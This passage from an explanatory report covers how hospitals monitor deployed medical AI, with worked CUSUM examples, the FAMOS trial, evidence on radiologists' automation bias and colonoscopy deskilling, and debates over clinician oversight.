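Andersen and colleagues call the relation between label-free signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable". In the running example, the AI's flag rate falls from 9% to 6.6% when the hospital scans more minor head injuries, although the AI is as sensitive and specific as before.

With enough data, a statistical test will detect shifts too small to matter. Suppose patients' average age rises from 61.0 to 61.3 years, with a standard deviation of 18 years. With 50,000 patients in each period, the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but few people would expect it to affect an AI that detects blood.

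Accuracy can also fall without any visible shift. Suppose the AI loses 100 of its 425 correct flags and gains 100 false ones. It still flags 900 scans in 10,000, and the scores could have the same distribution as before. But its sensitivity drops from 85% to 65%, and its positive predictive value drops from 47% to 36%. A new definition of a disease can have a similar effect.

### Control charts and the 3% to 8% example

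The quickest signal that uses a label is the disagreement rate. The Royal College's illustration is a rise from 3% to 8%, and a hospital could detect it with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to spot faults in production. The chart keeps a running total, *S*, that starts at zero and changes after every case:

*S* after this case = the larger of 0 and (*S* before + *w*)

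The weight *w* compares how likely the result would be at the bad rate, *p₁*, and at the normal rate, *p₀*:

- after a disagreement, *w* = ln(*p₁* / *p₀*)
- after an agreement, *w* = ln((1 − *p₁*) / (1 − *p₀*))

With *p₀* = 3% and *p₁* = 8%, each disagreement adds 0.98 to the total and each agreement subtracts 0.053, so about 19 agreements cancel out one disagreement. At the normal 3% disagreement rate, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of about 0.03 per case (0.08 × 0.98 − 0.92 × 0.053). If the hospital sets the alarm at 4, the total takes roughly 135 cases after the change to reach it. The true average is somewhat lower because the total can't fall below zero, but detecting any single change may take far more or fewer cases.

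A department that compares 30 cases a day reaches 135 cases in less than a week, while one that compares ten a week takes three months. The chart is also tuned to one size of change. If the rate rose only to 5%, the total would still tend to drift slightly downwards, and the alarm could take several hundred cases to sound.

The Royal College describes the rise as a difference between two audits but does not give the number of cases in each. With 100 cases per audit, the rise is from three disagreements to eight. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). With 200 cases per audit, the rise is from six to 16, and that chance falls to about 3%. A department would need about 325 cases per audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size at p < 0.05.

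The Royal College's advice is still reasonable, because it calls only for a closer look after such a rise. Weak evidence is enough to justify rereading eight disagreements, which takes less than half an hour, but not to justify switching the AI off or telling the supplier that the product has become worse.

A chart also needs a good estimate of the normal rate. Three disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a department that set *p₀* from a single audit of that size might be badly wrong. If the true normal rate were 5% rather than 3%, the chart would give a false alarm about every 400 cases instead of about every 3,200.

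### Rare conditions and late labels

Hospitals can chart missed bleeds in the same way, once they know which patients had one. Suppose the AI's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. With the alarm again set at 4, the chart would need about 120 confirmed bleeds to detect the fall. At a prevalence of 5%, that would take about 2,400 scans, or three months at 10,000 scans a year. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, it would take 12 years. Both figures assume that the hospital eventually learns of every case, including those that the AI and the radiologist both missed. Incomplete checking would slow detection and bias the chart.

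Hospitals could pool their results to detect a change sooner. This helps if they all have the same fault, such as a bad update from the supplier. It helps much less if the fault is in one hospital's scanner, because the other hospitals' results dilute its effect.

Faults take even longer to detect when labels arrive late. In the study of Google's mammography AI, researchers followed women for 39 months to find the cancers that screening had missed. A screening service that waited for equally complete data would learn of a fault more than three years after the fault began.

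Some measures that use labels also change when the AI has not. Positive predictive value, for instance, falls when the hospital in the running example scans more minor injuries. One source in Andersen and colleagues' review therefore divides it by the prevalence, a ratio known as lift, but lift in the example rises from 9.4 to 12.9, as if the AI had improved. Sensitivity and specificity stay constant in the example, so they are better measures to chart when the mix of patients is changing.

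For AI that predicts deterioration, a hospital also needs to check calibration. If the AI gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, about 100 of them should deteriorate. If 200 do, the AI is underestimating risk by half. Its AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks patients, can stay the same. But if all its predicted risks are half the true risks, a ward that acts at a predicted 20% is waiting until the risk is 40%.

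*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of how seven models for predicting acute kidney injury performed over nine years. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened as the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. Calibration can also appear to worsen when treatment prevents the predicted events, so the outcomes need careful interpretation.

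### False alarms across many models

One false alarm in 3,200 cases is tolerable for a single chart, since 10,000 cases a year would produce only about three. But a hospital with 20 AI products, each handling 10,000 cases a year and charted separately by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and ward, would get about 300 false alarms a year. That is more than one for every working day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

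Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 6 would cut false alarms to about 40 a year, but detecting a change would then take roughly 200 cases instead of 135. For a group that makes up a tenth of one product's patients, 200 cases take more than two months to collect.

The hospital can't avoid the problem by charting only the overall rate. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% in that tenth of patients and stays at 3% in the rest, the overall rate rises only to 3.5%.

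Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should use formal hypothesis tests, with error rates set in advance, to decide whether an AI's performance has changed. They see current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. For hospitals with many monitors, they point to procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, regardless of how many tests are running.

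Their proposal keeps two questions apart. One test asks whether the data have changed since deployment. If they have, another asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin, τ:

- null hypothesis: earlier performance − current performance ≤ τ
- alternative hypothesis: earlier performance − current performance > τ

The next step is to search for the patients most affected. Separating the tests keeps a harmless change in patients' ages from counting as a failure of the AI. To set τ, the hospital must also decide beforehand how large a loss matters clinically, which a chart of divergence scores doesn't require.

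Dolin and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. An AI that keeps learning from new cases could adapt, but it needs a steady supply of labels, and its constant changes make it hard to audit. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify and doesn't show which patients are affected. Conformal methods, which measure how unusual new cases are compared with old ones, tend to detect a change only after performance has fallen.

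There is a strong case for stating error rates in advance, but the tests are easy to misread when labels are scarce. The null hypothesis is that performance is still acceptable, so a hospital with little data will usually fail to reject it. Suppose sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 75% and the tolerated loss, τ, is five percentage points. An exact test on 50 confirmed bleeds, at the usual 5% level, would detect the fall only 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, the hospital might record that the AI had passed. To claim that the AI is still good enough, the hospital would need to reverse the hypotheses and show that a loss larger than τ is unlikely.

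If a hospital tests performance only after a label-free test has found a change in the inputs, it will miss drops in performance that occur without such a change. Dolin and colleagues have a separate test for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but it requires labels. They also assume that cases within each period are independent, but the intensive care AI in Bern produced more than 1,000 records per patient. Treating each record as a separate patient would make the evidence look far stronger than it was.

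### FAMOS: a trial at two hospital trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried several of these methods together at two large National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. "Federated" means each trust processes its own data and shares only summary results. The platform comes from Newton's Tree, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The team ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

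To monitor inputs, FAMOS used an image model to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, reduced these to 27 combined measurements, and calculated how far each X-ray lay from the average. It marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as outliers. Luis and colleagues attribute 90% of these to real image-quality issues, such as poor positioning, implants and artefacts, which suggests the method finds X-rays worth checking. The number of outliers is less informative. The team set the cut-off just above the distance that 90% of the same X-rays fell below, so almost any collection of X-rays would have produced slightly under 10% outliers.

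The team monitored the AI's outputs with a CUSUM that adjusts for the patient's age and sex. A model fitted to baseline cases estimates the chance, *p*, that the AI will report a given finding in such a patient. One chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds. It adds ln(2 / (1 + *p*)) when the AI reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + *p*) when it doesn't. A positive result adds 0.60 if *p* is 10%, but only 0.36 if *p* is 40%, because the finding was more likely in that patient. A run of elderly patients is therefore less likely to set off an alarm. A second chart is designed to detect a halving of the odds.

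Both products reported most findings at a stable rate. One product gave three signals because it reported one kind of lung opacity more often than expected, and calcification of the aortic arch and an unfolded aorta less often. The other gave one signal because it reported a mediastinal mass (a mass in the middle of the chest) more often than expected. The team set each chart to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for running many charts. Two products with 20 findings each would need 80 charts, and chance alone would produce four signals from that many on average. Neither supplier updated its product during the study, and the team did not introduce a fault on purpose, so the results can't show whether FAMOS would detect a real fault.

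These results come from only one site because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the team tried to extract the second site's data. Luis and colleagues treat the loss as a finding and recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

The team also asked four readers at each site to accept or reject the AI's output on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI showed no trend at the first site but rose from about 70% to about 83% at the second, according to the fitted model (p = 0.02), although no single reader crossed the control limits. Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* says that one site showed "higher automation bias". The study's own interpretation is more cautious. Nobody established which of the AI's outputs were right, so the readers may have been learning when to trust it.

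Either explanation makes a chart of how often readers disagree with the AI harder to interpret. Suppose the AI's errors double from 3% to 6% of cases while readers go from catching all of them to catching half. The disagreement rate would stay at 3%, so the chart would not show the increase in errors.

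## How clinicians' use changes and whether they still catch errors

A steady disagreement rate can hide missed errors, so a hospital also needs to know how clinicians use the AI's results and whether they still notice wrong ones. The hospital can learn much from the log about how clinicians use the results, but to test whether they notice errors, it needs cases in which someone knows the right answer.

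### Measures of use

The simplest measure of use is the share of results that clinicians open. Kadoury and colleagues report that the number of procedures in which clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute consulted a PACS-AI result rose from roughly 50 to roughly 110 a month over six months. A share is more informative than a count, which can grow just because the hospital treats more patients or gives more clinicians access. The 413 angiogram studies mentioned earlier average about 260 a month. If all 110 procedures were among those 260, clinicians consulted a result in about 40% of cases. Growing use suggests that clinicians find the results worth opening, but they may still accept wrong ones.

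Time to response is the time between a result arriving and a clinician opening it. In the sample log record shown earlier, it was 17 minutes. The hospital should compare when the radiologist opened the result with when she signed her report, because a result she opened after signing can't have influenced what she wrote.

Acceptance is the share of AI results that match the clinician's own conclusion, and the hospital needs separate figures for flagged and unflagged scans. In the running example, a radiologist who was always right and never looked at the AI would agree with it on 94.5% of all scans but only 47% of flagged scans. Her overall agreement would look like trust in the AI. Breaking acceptance down by clinician shows whether a change comes from the whole department or a few people.

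The log can also show whether clinicians are using the AI on patients it isn't intended for. If the AI for brain bleeds is approved only for adults, the hospital can count the runs on patients under 18. For other products, the order code may be more useful than age, since it can distinguish a scan ordered to look for a blood clot from one ordered for another reason. Accuracy can also vary among the patients a model is approved for. CathEF, one of the Montreal models, performed worse on patients whose heart attack was caused by a blockage in the right coronary artery. If such patients became more common, the model would become less accurate overall, even if no one misused it.

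### Five years of AI for pulmonary embolism

The most detailed published record of these measures comes from a large US academic health system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024, ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan up the reading list and showed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image. Otherwise the scan kept its place and got a grey marker.

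The researchers used software to extract each radiologist's diagnosis from the report and compared it with the AI's result. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans. Radiologists confirmed 84% of its flags on average and agreed with 97% of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year after it was introduced, but only about 12% by the second year, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed clots on 2% to 3% of the scans it had not flagged.

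Some of the fall may reflect changes in who read the scans. The reports came from 309 radiologists before the AI was introduced and 187 afterwards, and the average radiologist appeared in the data for only 1.7 years in either period. The supplier also integrated the AI more closely with the reading software during the study, and only the sites that started in 2019 could contribute a fifth year of data.

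Five years after the rollout, the median radiologist rejected none of the flags, but those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Women accepted 88% of flags and men 82% (p = 0.037), and years of experience made no clear difference.

Chance probably accounts for part of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month once the AI was in use, which works out to about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting any flag, 41% of those who saw seven flags would reject none, and about 4% would reject three or more, a rejection rate of at least 43%. A hospital that wants to compare individuals should therefore combine several years of flags or limit the comparison to radiologists who see many.

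The system also recorded whether a radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's preview image before signing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Flags the radiologist hovered over | Flags the radiologist accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The radiologists who hovered over the preview least and those who hovered most accepted the same share of flags. The study suggests that the first group relied on their own reading instead of the AI, while the second examined the AI's evidence closely and found reasons to reject some of its flags. If so, two departments with the same acceptance rate could be using the AI in opposite ways. Hovering is only a rough measure of attention, because a radiologist can study the suspicious artery in the scan itself without moving the cursor over the preview.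 Every hover was recorded as lasting one minute, probably because of how the software stored the data.

Timestamps showed that, for the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, and she responded within four minutes. The AI was therefore working mostly as a second check, although the hospital had installed it partly to move urgent scans up the list. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the AI and 3.7 hours with it. A hospital that knew only that the AI reordered the list might have assumed that diagnoses had become faster.

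Death rates also stayed about the same after the AI was introduced. That is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether radiologists were still catching the AI's errors. Radiologists rejected a flag on fewer than 2% of scans, so even a large change in how well they judged flags would barely affect the death rate among all patients.

Later scans are a limited check on the rejected flags. Judging by the study's percentages, 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of the radiologist rejecting their flag. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in eight of these patients and no clot in 17. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed those eight clots, or they may have formed later. Patients who return for a scan are also more likely to be ill than those who don't. Later scans are even less useful for checking accepted flags, because treatment may have cleared the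 clot by then.

### What rising acceptance can mean

Clinicians may accept more of an AI's flags for three main reasons: the AI has improved, they have learned which flags to trust, or they have stopped checking (automation bias). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was learning or automation bias. They add that radiologists may also agree with the AI to avoid blame for a missed clot.

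The running example shows how similar these can look. Radiologists start by accepting 404 of the 425 true flags and 142 of the 475 false ones, or 61% of all flags. Suppose acceptance then rises to 75%:

| Explanation | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI raises fewer false flags (189 instead of 475) | 404 of 425 | 57 of 189 | 75% |
| Radiologists check less | 404 of 425 | 271 of 475 | 75% |
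| Radiologists learn to recognise every true flag | 425 of 425 | 142 of 475 | 63% |

Patients are better off if the AI improved, but if radiologists are checking less, 129 more patients a year are falsely diagnosed with a brain bleed. Radiologists in this example were already accepting 95% of true flags, so learning to recognise them can't explain the rise.

The flag rate helps distinguish the first explanation from the others. An improved AI would raise 614 flags instead of 900, and the hospital would see the drop in the log at once. If the flag rate is unchanged, the hospital can compare the acceptance rate with the AI's positive predictive value. If radiologists accept 675 of the 900 flags, and an expert rereads a sample and estimates that only 425 of the 900 are true, at least 250 of the accepted flags must be false.

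The same reasoning applies to pulmonary embolism. If the AI's flag rate stayed at 10.7% while the rejection rate fell by 18 percentage points, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 1.9 points. That rise would be hard to see in the study's monthly figures, which ranged from 7% to 14%, but easier to see in a comparison of whole years. Such a rise would suggest that the radiologists had changed rather than the AI, but a reference standard would still be needed to tell whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

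### Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Experiments can separate trust from inattention because the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known one, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

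Those gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the two by recording each participant's answer before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. By these figures, the participants as a group would still gain about four points on average from an AI that was wrong half the time, so a hospital that measured only average accuracy would miss the harm from wrong results.

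Clinicians can also follow advice that they say they don't trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI overall and more on its correct advice than its incorrect advice. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, which may have made errors easier to spot. In either case, surveying staff about trust is a poor substitute for recording which recommendations they accepted.

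In all of these experiments, the clinician could see the AI's wrong answer, but a missing flag can also affect clinicians. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. At those rates, radiologists in the running example would find 53 of the 75 bleeds that the AI misses if they worked without it, but only 29 if they worked with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so its figures are unlikely to apply directly to a hospital. But they suggest that radiologists could become less alert on unflagged scans without any sign of a problem in a log of accepted and rejected flags.

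Training may not prevent these errors. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious planted errors in three of six written cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose model had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course might still have reduced the harm.

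Seniority does not fully protect clinicians either, as the experienced radiologists in the 2023 study showed. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior readers tend to gain the most from correct AI and lose the most from incorrect AI, but in its own data emergency specialists also improved greatly on subtle cases. Clinicians who gain that much from the AI on hard cases may also struggle to spot its errors there.

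These studies show that clinicians can be misled, but they give little idea of how often it happens in practice. The AI's errors were usually more common than in real use, and no patient depended on the answer. Clinicians in an experiment may follow advice more readily because nothing is at stake, or check it more carefully because they know they are being watched. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI. The tendency to follow wrong advice may therefore have more to do with taking advice in general than with AI.

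### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Clinicians who use an AI every day might also become worse at working without it. They would then be less able to notice its errors or to manage when it fails.

The main evidence for such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight these growths on screen. The centres were in a trial that automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the day, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before it arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the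 AI arrived, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

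Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less attentive without it. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups might have become worse at unaided examinations.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would fall with or without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill. The lower rate with AI could be due to chance, but it makes a change in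 patients more plausible.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises further objections. It isn't clear that all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group. The study also lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier doctors might have hurried, which would lower detection without any loss of skill. Zhou adds that detection was low from the start, so the result may not apply to US doctors, whose target is 35%.

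The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors in the study, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 male doctors, it fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centres where it started highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The overall result may therefore depend heavily on a few doctors.

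A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
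| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the result for experienced doctors has a wide margin of error and is compatible with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

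The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might disappear once doctors stop using the AI. They also cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. For now, a lasting loss of skill is possible but unproven. Hospitals can look for a temporary loss by comparing clinicians' unaided performance before the AI arrives with their performance on days when it is off, provided they also check whether the patients have changed.

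### Price's argument and the replies

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This review is a weak final safeguard if clinicians often miss the AI's errors. W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that it is too much to ask of clinicians.

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes three levels of oversight: national bodies such as the FDA review products, hospitals test them locally, and individual clinicians check that the AI is suitable for the patient in front of them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price thinks the burden tends to shift to individual clinicians. FDA guidance relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation, and smaller hospitals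 often lack the staff to test AI themselves.

Price argues that clinicians can't carry that burden because many know little about how AI fails, they are short of time, and they are prone to automation bias. Some errors are also invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors would have noticed many false alerts, but they had no way to count the sepsis cases the model missed.

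Price's other objection is that a suitable clinician may not be available. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagined an AI that can do some of an ophthalmologist's work. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer, the AI is no help to a clinic that doesn't have one.

Price would keep clinicians involved in some settings. There, he wants hospitals to tell them exactly what to do, because checking a result for accuracy is a different task from explaining it kindly to a patient. He also wants hospitals to monitor the combined performance of the clinician and the AI. In the longer term, he wants developers to test how well AI works with minimal help from clinicians, so that it can be used safely where expertise is scarce, and he wants experts to audit random samples of its output.

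Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, adds evidence from problems reported to the FDA. Most reports concerned technical faults, but those about human use or workflow were four times as likely to involve patient harm. The ratio may be inflated if people seldom report a workflow problem unless it hurts someone. The finding still supports his view that hospitals should monitor how people use the AI as well as the software. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, goes further and calls human oversight more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection.

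Defenders of clinician review point out that medicine involves more than giving correct answers. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, who takes this view and stresses human judgment and intuition. A clinician may know that the patient has refused surgery or that the scan belongs to someone else, and these facts may not be in the data the AI receives.

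There is also good evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sensitivity was higher, specificity was the same, and reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed. In another trial, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians did not improve on the AI's answers in those cases.

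Imperfect review can still prevent a lot of harm. In the running example, radiologists who accept 30% of the false flags reject the other 333, and they find 55 of the 75 bleeds that the AI misses. Removing the radiologists would make sense only if the AI became much more accurate or if something else caught those errors. Price's argument is most persuasive for places without specialists and for errors that become visible only across many patients, and it is weaker for a brain bleed that a radiologist can see on the scan.

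Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that clinician review protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene. A hospital can check each of these conditions before it counts clinician review as a safeguard.

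### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

One remedy is for clinicians to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this "independent first-pass assessment", and recommends that clinicians stop to think when the AI conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The first-pass assessment should help most with unflagged scans, because the radiologist finishes searching the scan before learning that the AI didn't flag it.

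If radiologists record a conclusion before seeing the AI's result, and the log contains both that conclusion and the final one, the hospital can count how often the AI's result led them to change their minds. An expert can then reread those scans to see whether the changes were for the better. A wrong result can still influence radiologists who work this way. In the radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy even though they had already given their own answer.

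Having radiologists record a first impression before they see the AI's result also conflicts with using AI to prioritize scans. If a flagged scan jumps to the top of the list, the radiologist can guess the AI's result before she opens the scan. A hospital could hide the overlay until she has recorded her impression, but to hide the flag completely, it would have to give up the faster reading of urgent scans.

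### Planted test cases

Hospitals can directly test whether clinicians notice AI errors by giving them cases where the correct answer is known and the AI result is wrong. The sepsis article recommends such simulations for training. They could also show things that a log can't, such as whether the readers in the FAMOS trial who agreed more with the AI over time had learned when to trust it.

A hospital may not need planted cases to measure what share of false flags radiologists catch, because the expert rereading described earlier also shows this (70% in the running example). Repeating the rereading each year would show whether that share was falling.

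Planted cases are more useful for bleeds that the AI misses, because rereading 400 unflagged scans turns up only about three real ones. Suppose each of a department's 20 radiologists is given ten old, unflagged scans a year that each contain a subtle bleed. If they find 140 of the 200 bleeds, the department's catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. For one radiologist who finds seven of her ten, the interval is 35% to 93%, so the test is suitable for judging the department but not individuals.

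The test scans should be spread thinly through ordinary work, because radiologists who know that a session is a test will probably look harder than usual, making the result too optimistic. But each test scan in a live worklist takes time from real patients, and a planted bleed must never reach a treating doctor as a real result. The hospital would need a test identity for each scan, a way to withdraw it as soon as the radiologist signs the report, and staff who had agreed to the practice in advance.

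### Showing the AI's uncertainty

If an AI displays the uncertainty of each result, clinicians can spend more time on the doubtful ones. They could then distinguish a flag with a score of 0.52 from one with 0.97. Sánchez prefers explicit estimates of uncertainty to explanations produced after the prediction, such as a coloured map of the areas that supposedly influenced it. Such explanations may not reflect how the AI reached its answer, and they can raise trust without helping clinicians tell correct results from incorrect ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

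Uncertainty displays have a similar weakness when the AI is confidently wrong. If a scan with a bleed gets a score of 0.03, a radiologist who sees that score has even less reason to look closely. The scores also need to be well calibrated. A hospital could test the display with the same planted cases, including some confident errors, and compare how many of those cases radiologists catch with and without it.

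*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. This is a reason to prefer designs that make checking easy. For example, an overlay that marks a suspected bleed lets a radiologist check it in seconds, while a bare risk score for deterioration gives a ward doctor nothing specific to examine.

### Protected time

All of these remedies take time, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the AI, is a particular risk when clinicians are short of time or have a heavy workload. It also points out that hospitals often introduce AI to save clinicians effort, but clinicians may save that effort by checking the AI's output less.

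The pulmonary embolism study gives only weak evidence about workload. The average number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while rejections fell, but many other things also changed during that period. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.12 across the day, evening and night shifts). Time of day is also a poor measure of how busy a radiologist is.

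One more minute on each of the 900 flags in the running example would take 15 hours a year, while one more minute on each of the 9,100 unflagged scans would take about 152. Extra time on the flags would not catch the 75 missed bleeds, which are among the unflagged scans, though a hospital might start with the flags because they would take less time. If AI shortens the reading of ordinary scans, as it did in the Swedish trial, the hospital could use some of the saved time to check unflagged scans instead of using all of it to see new patients.

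## When treatment changes the outcome the AI predicted

An AI that predicts deterioration is harder to check than one that flags brain bleeds, because its alerts are meant to prompt treatment. If the treatment succeeds, it prevents the event that would have shown that the alert was correct.

### A working AI that appears to fail

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate without treatment. The AI flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

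| | Would deteriorate untreated | Deteriorate in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| 800 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 patients | 100 | 60 |

The AI's true positive predictive value is 40% (80 of 200), but the hospital's records show 20% (40 of 200). Its true sensitivity is 80% (80 of 100), but the records show 67% (40 of 60). If *v* is the true positive predictive value, *s* the true sensitivity and *e* the share of flagged deteriorations that treatment prevents, then:

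apparent positive predictive value = *v* × (1 − *e*)

apparent sensitivity = *s* × (1 − *e*) / (1 − *s* × *e*)

Better treatment makes the AI appear less accurate. If the treatment saved 90% of the 80 patients, the apparent positive predictive value would be 4% and the apparent sensitivity 29%. A drift chart based on these figures could trigger an alarm just because nurses had started to respond faster. The chart could also fail to show a real fault. If the AI found only 60 of the 100 patients and slower treatment saved only a third of them, 40 flagged patients would deteriorate, and the apparent positive predictive value would still be 20%.

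Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large the effect can become. They took a published deterioration model and altered its patient records as if doctors had acted on its alerts, marking more of the flagged patients as treated and removing some of their bad outcomes. The model's scores stayed the same, but its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more frequent and more effective. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores did better than patients with low ones, as happens when doctors rescue most of the high-risk patients.

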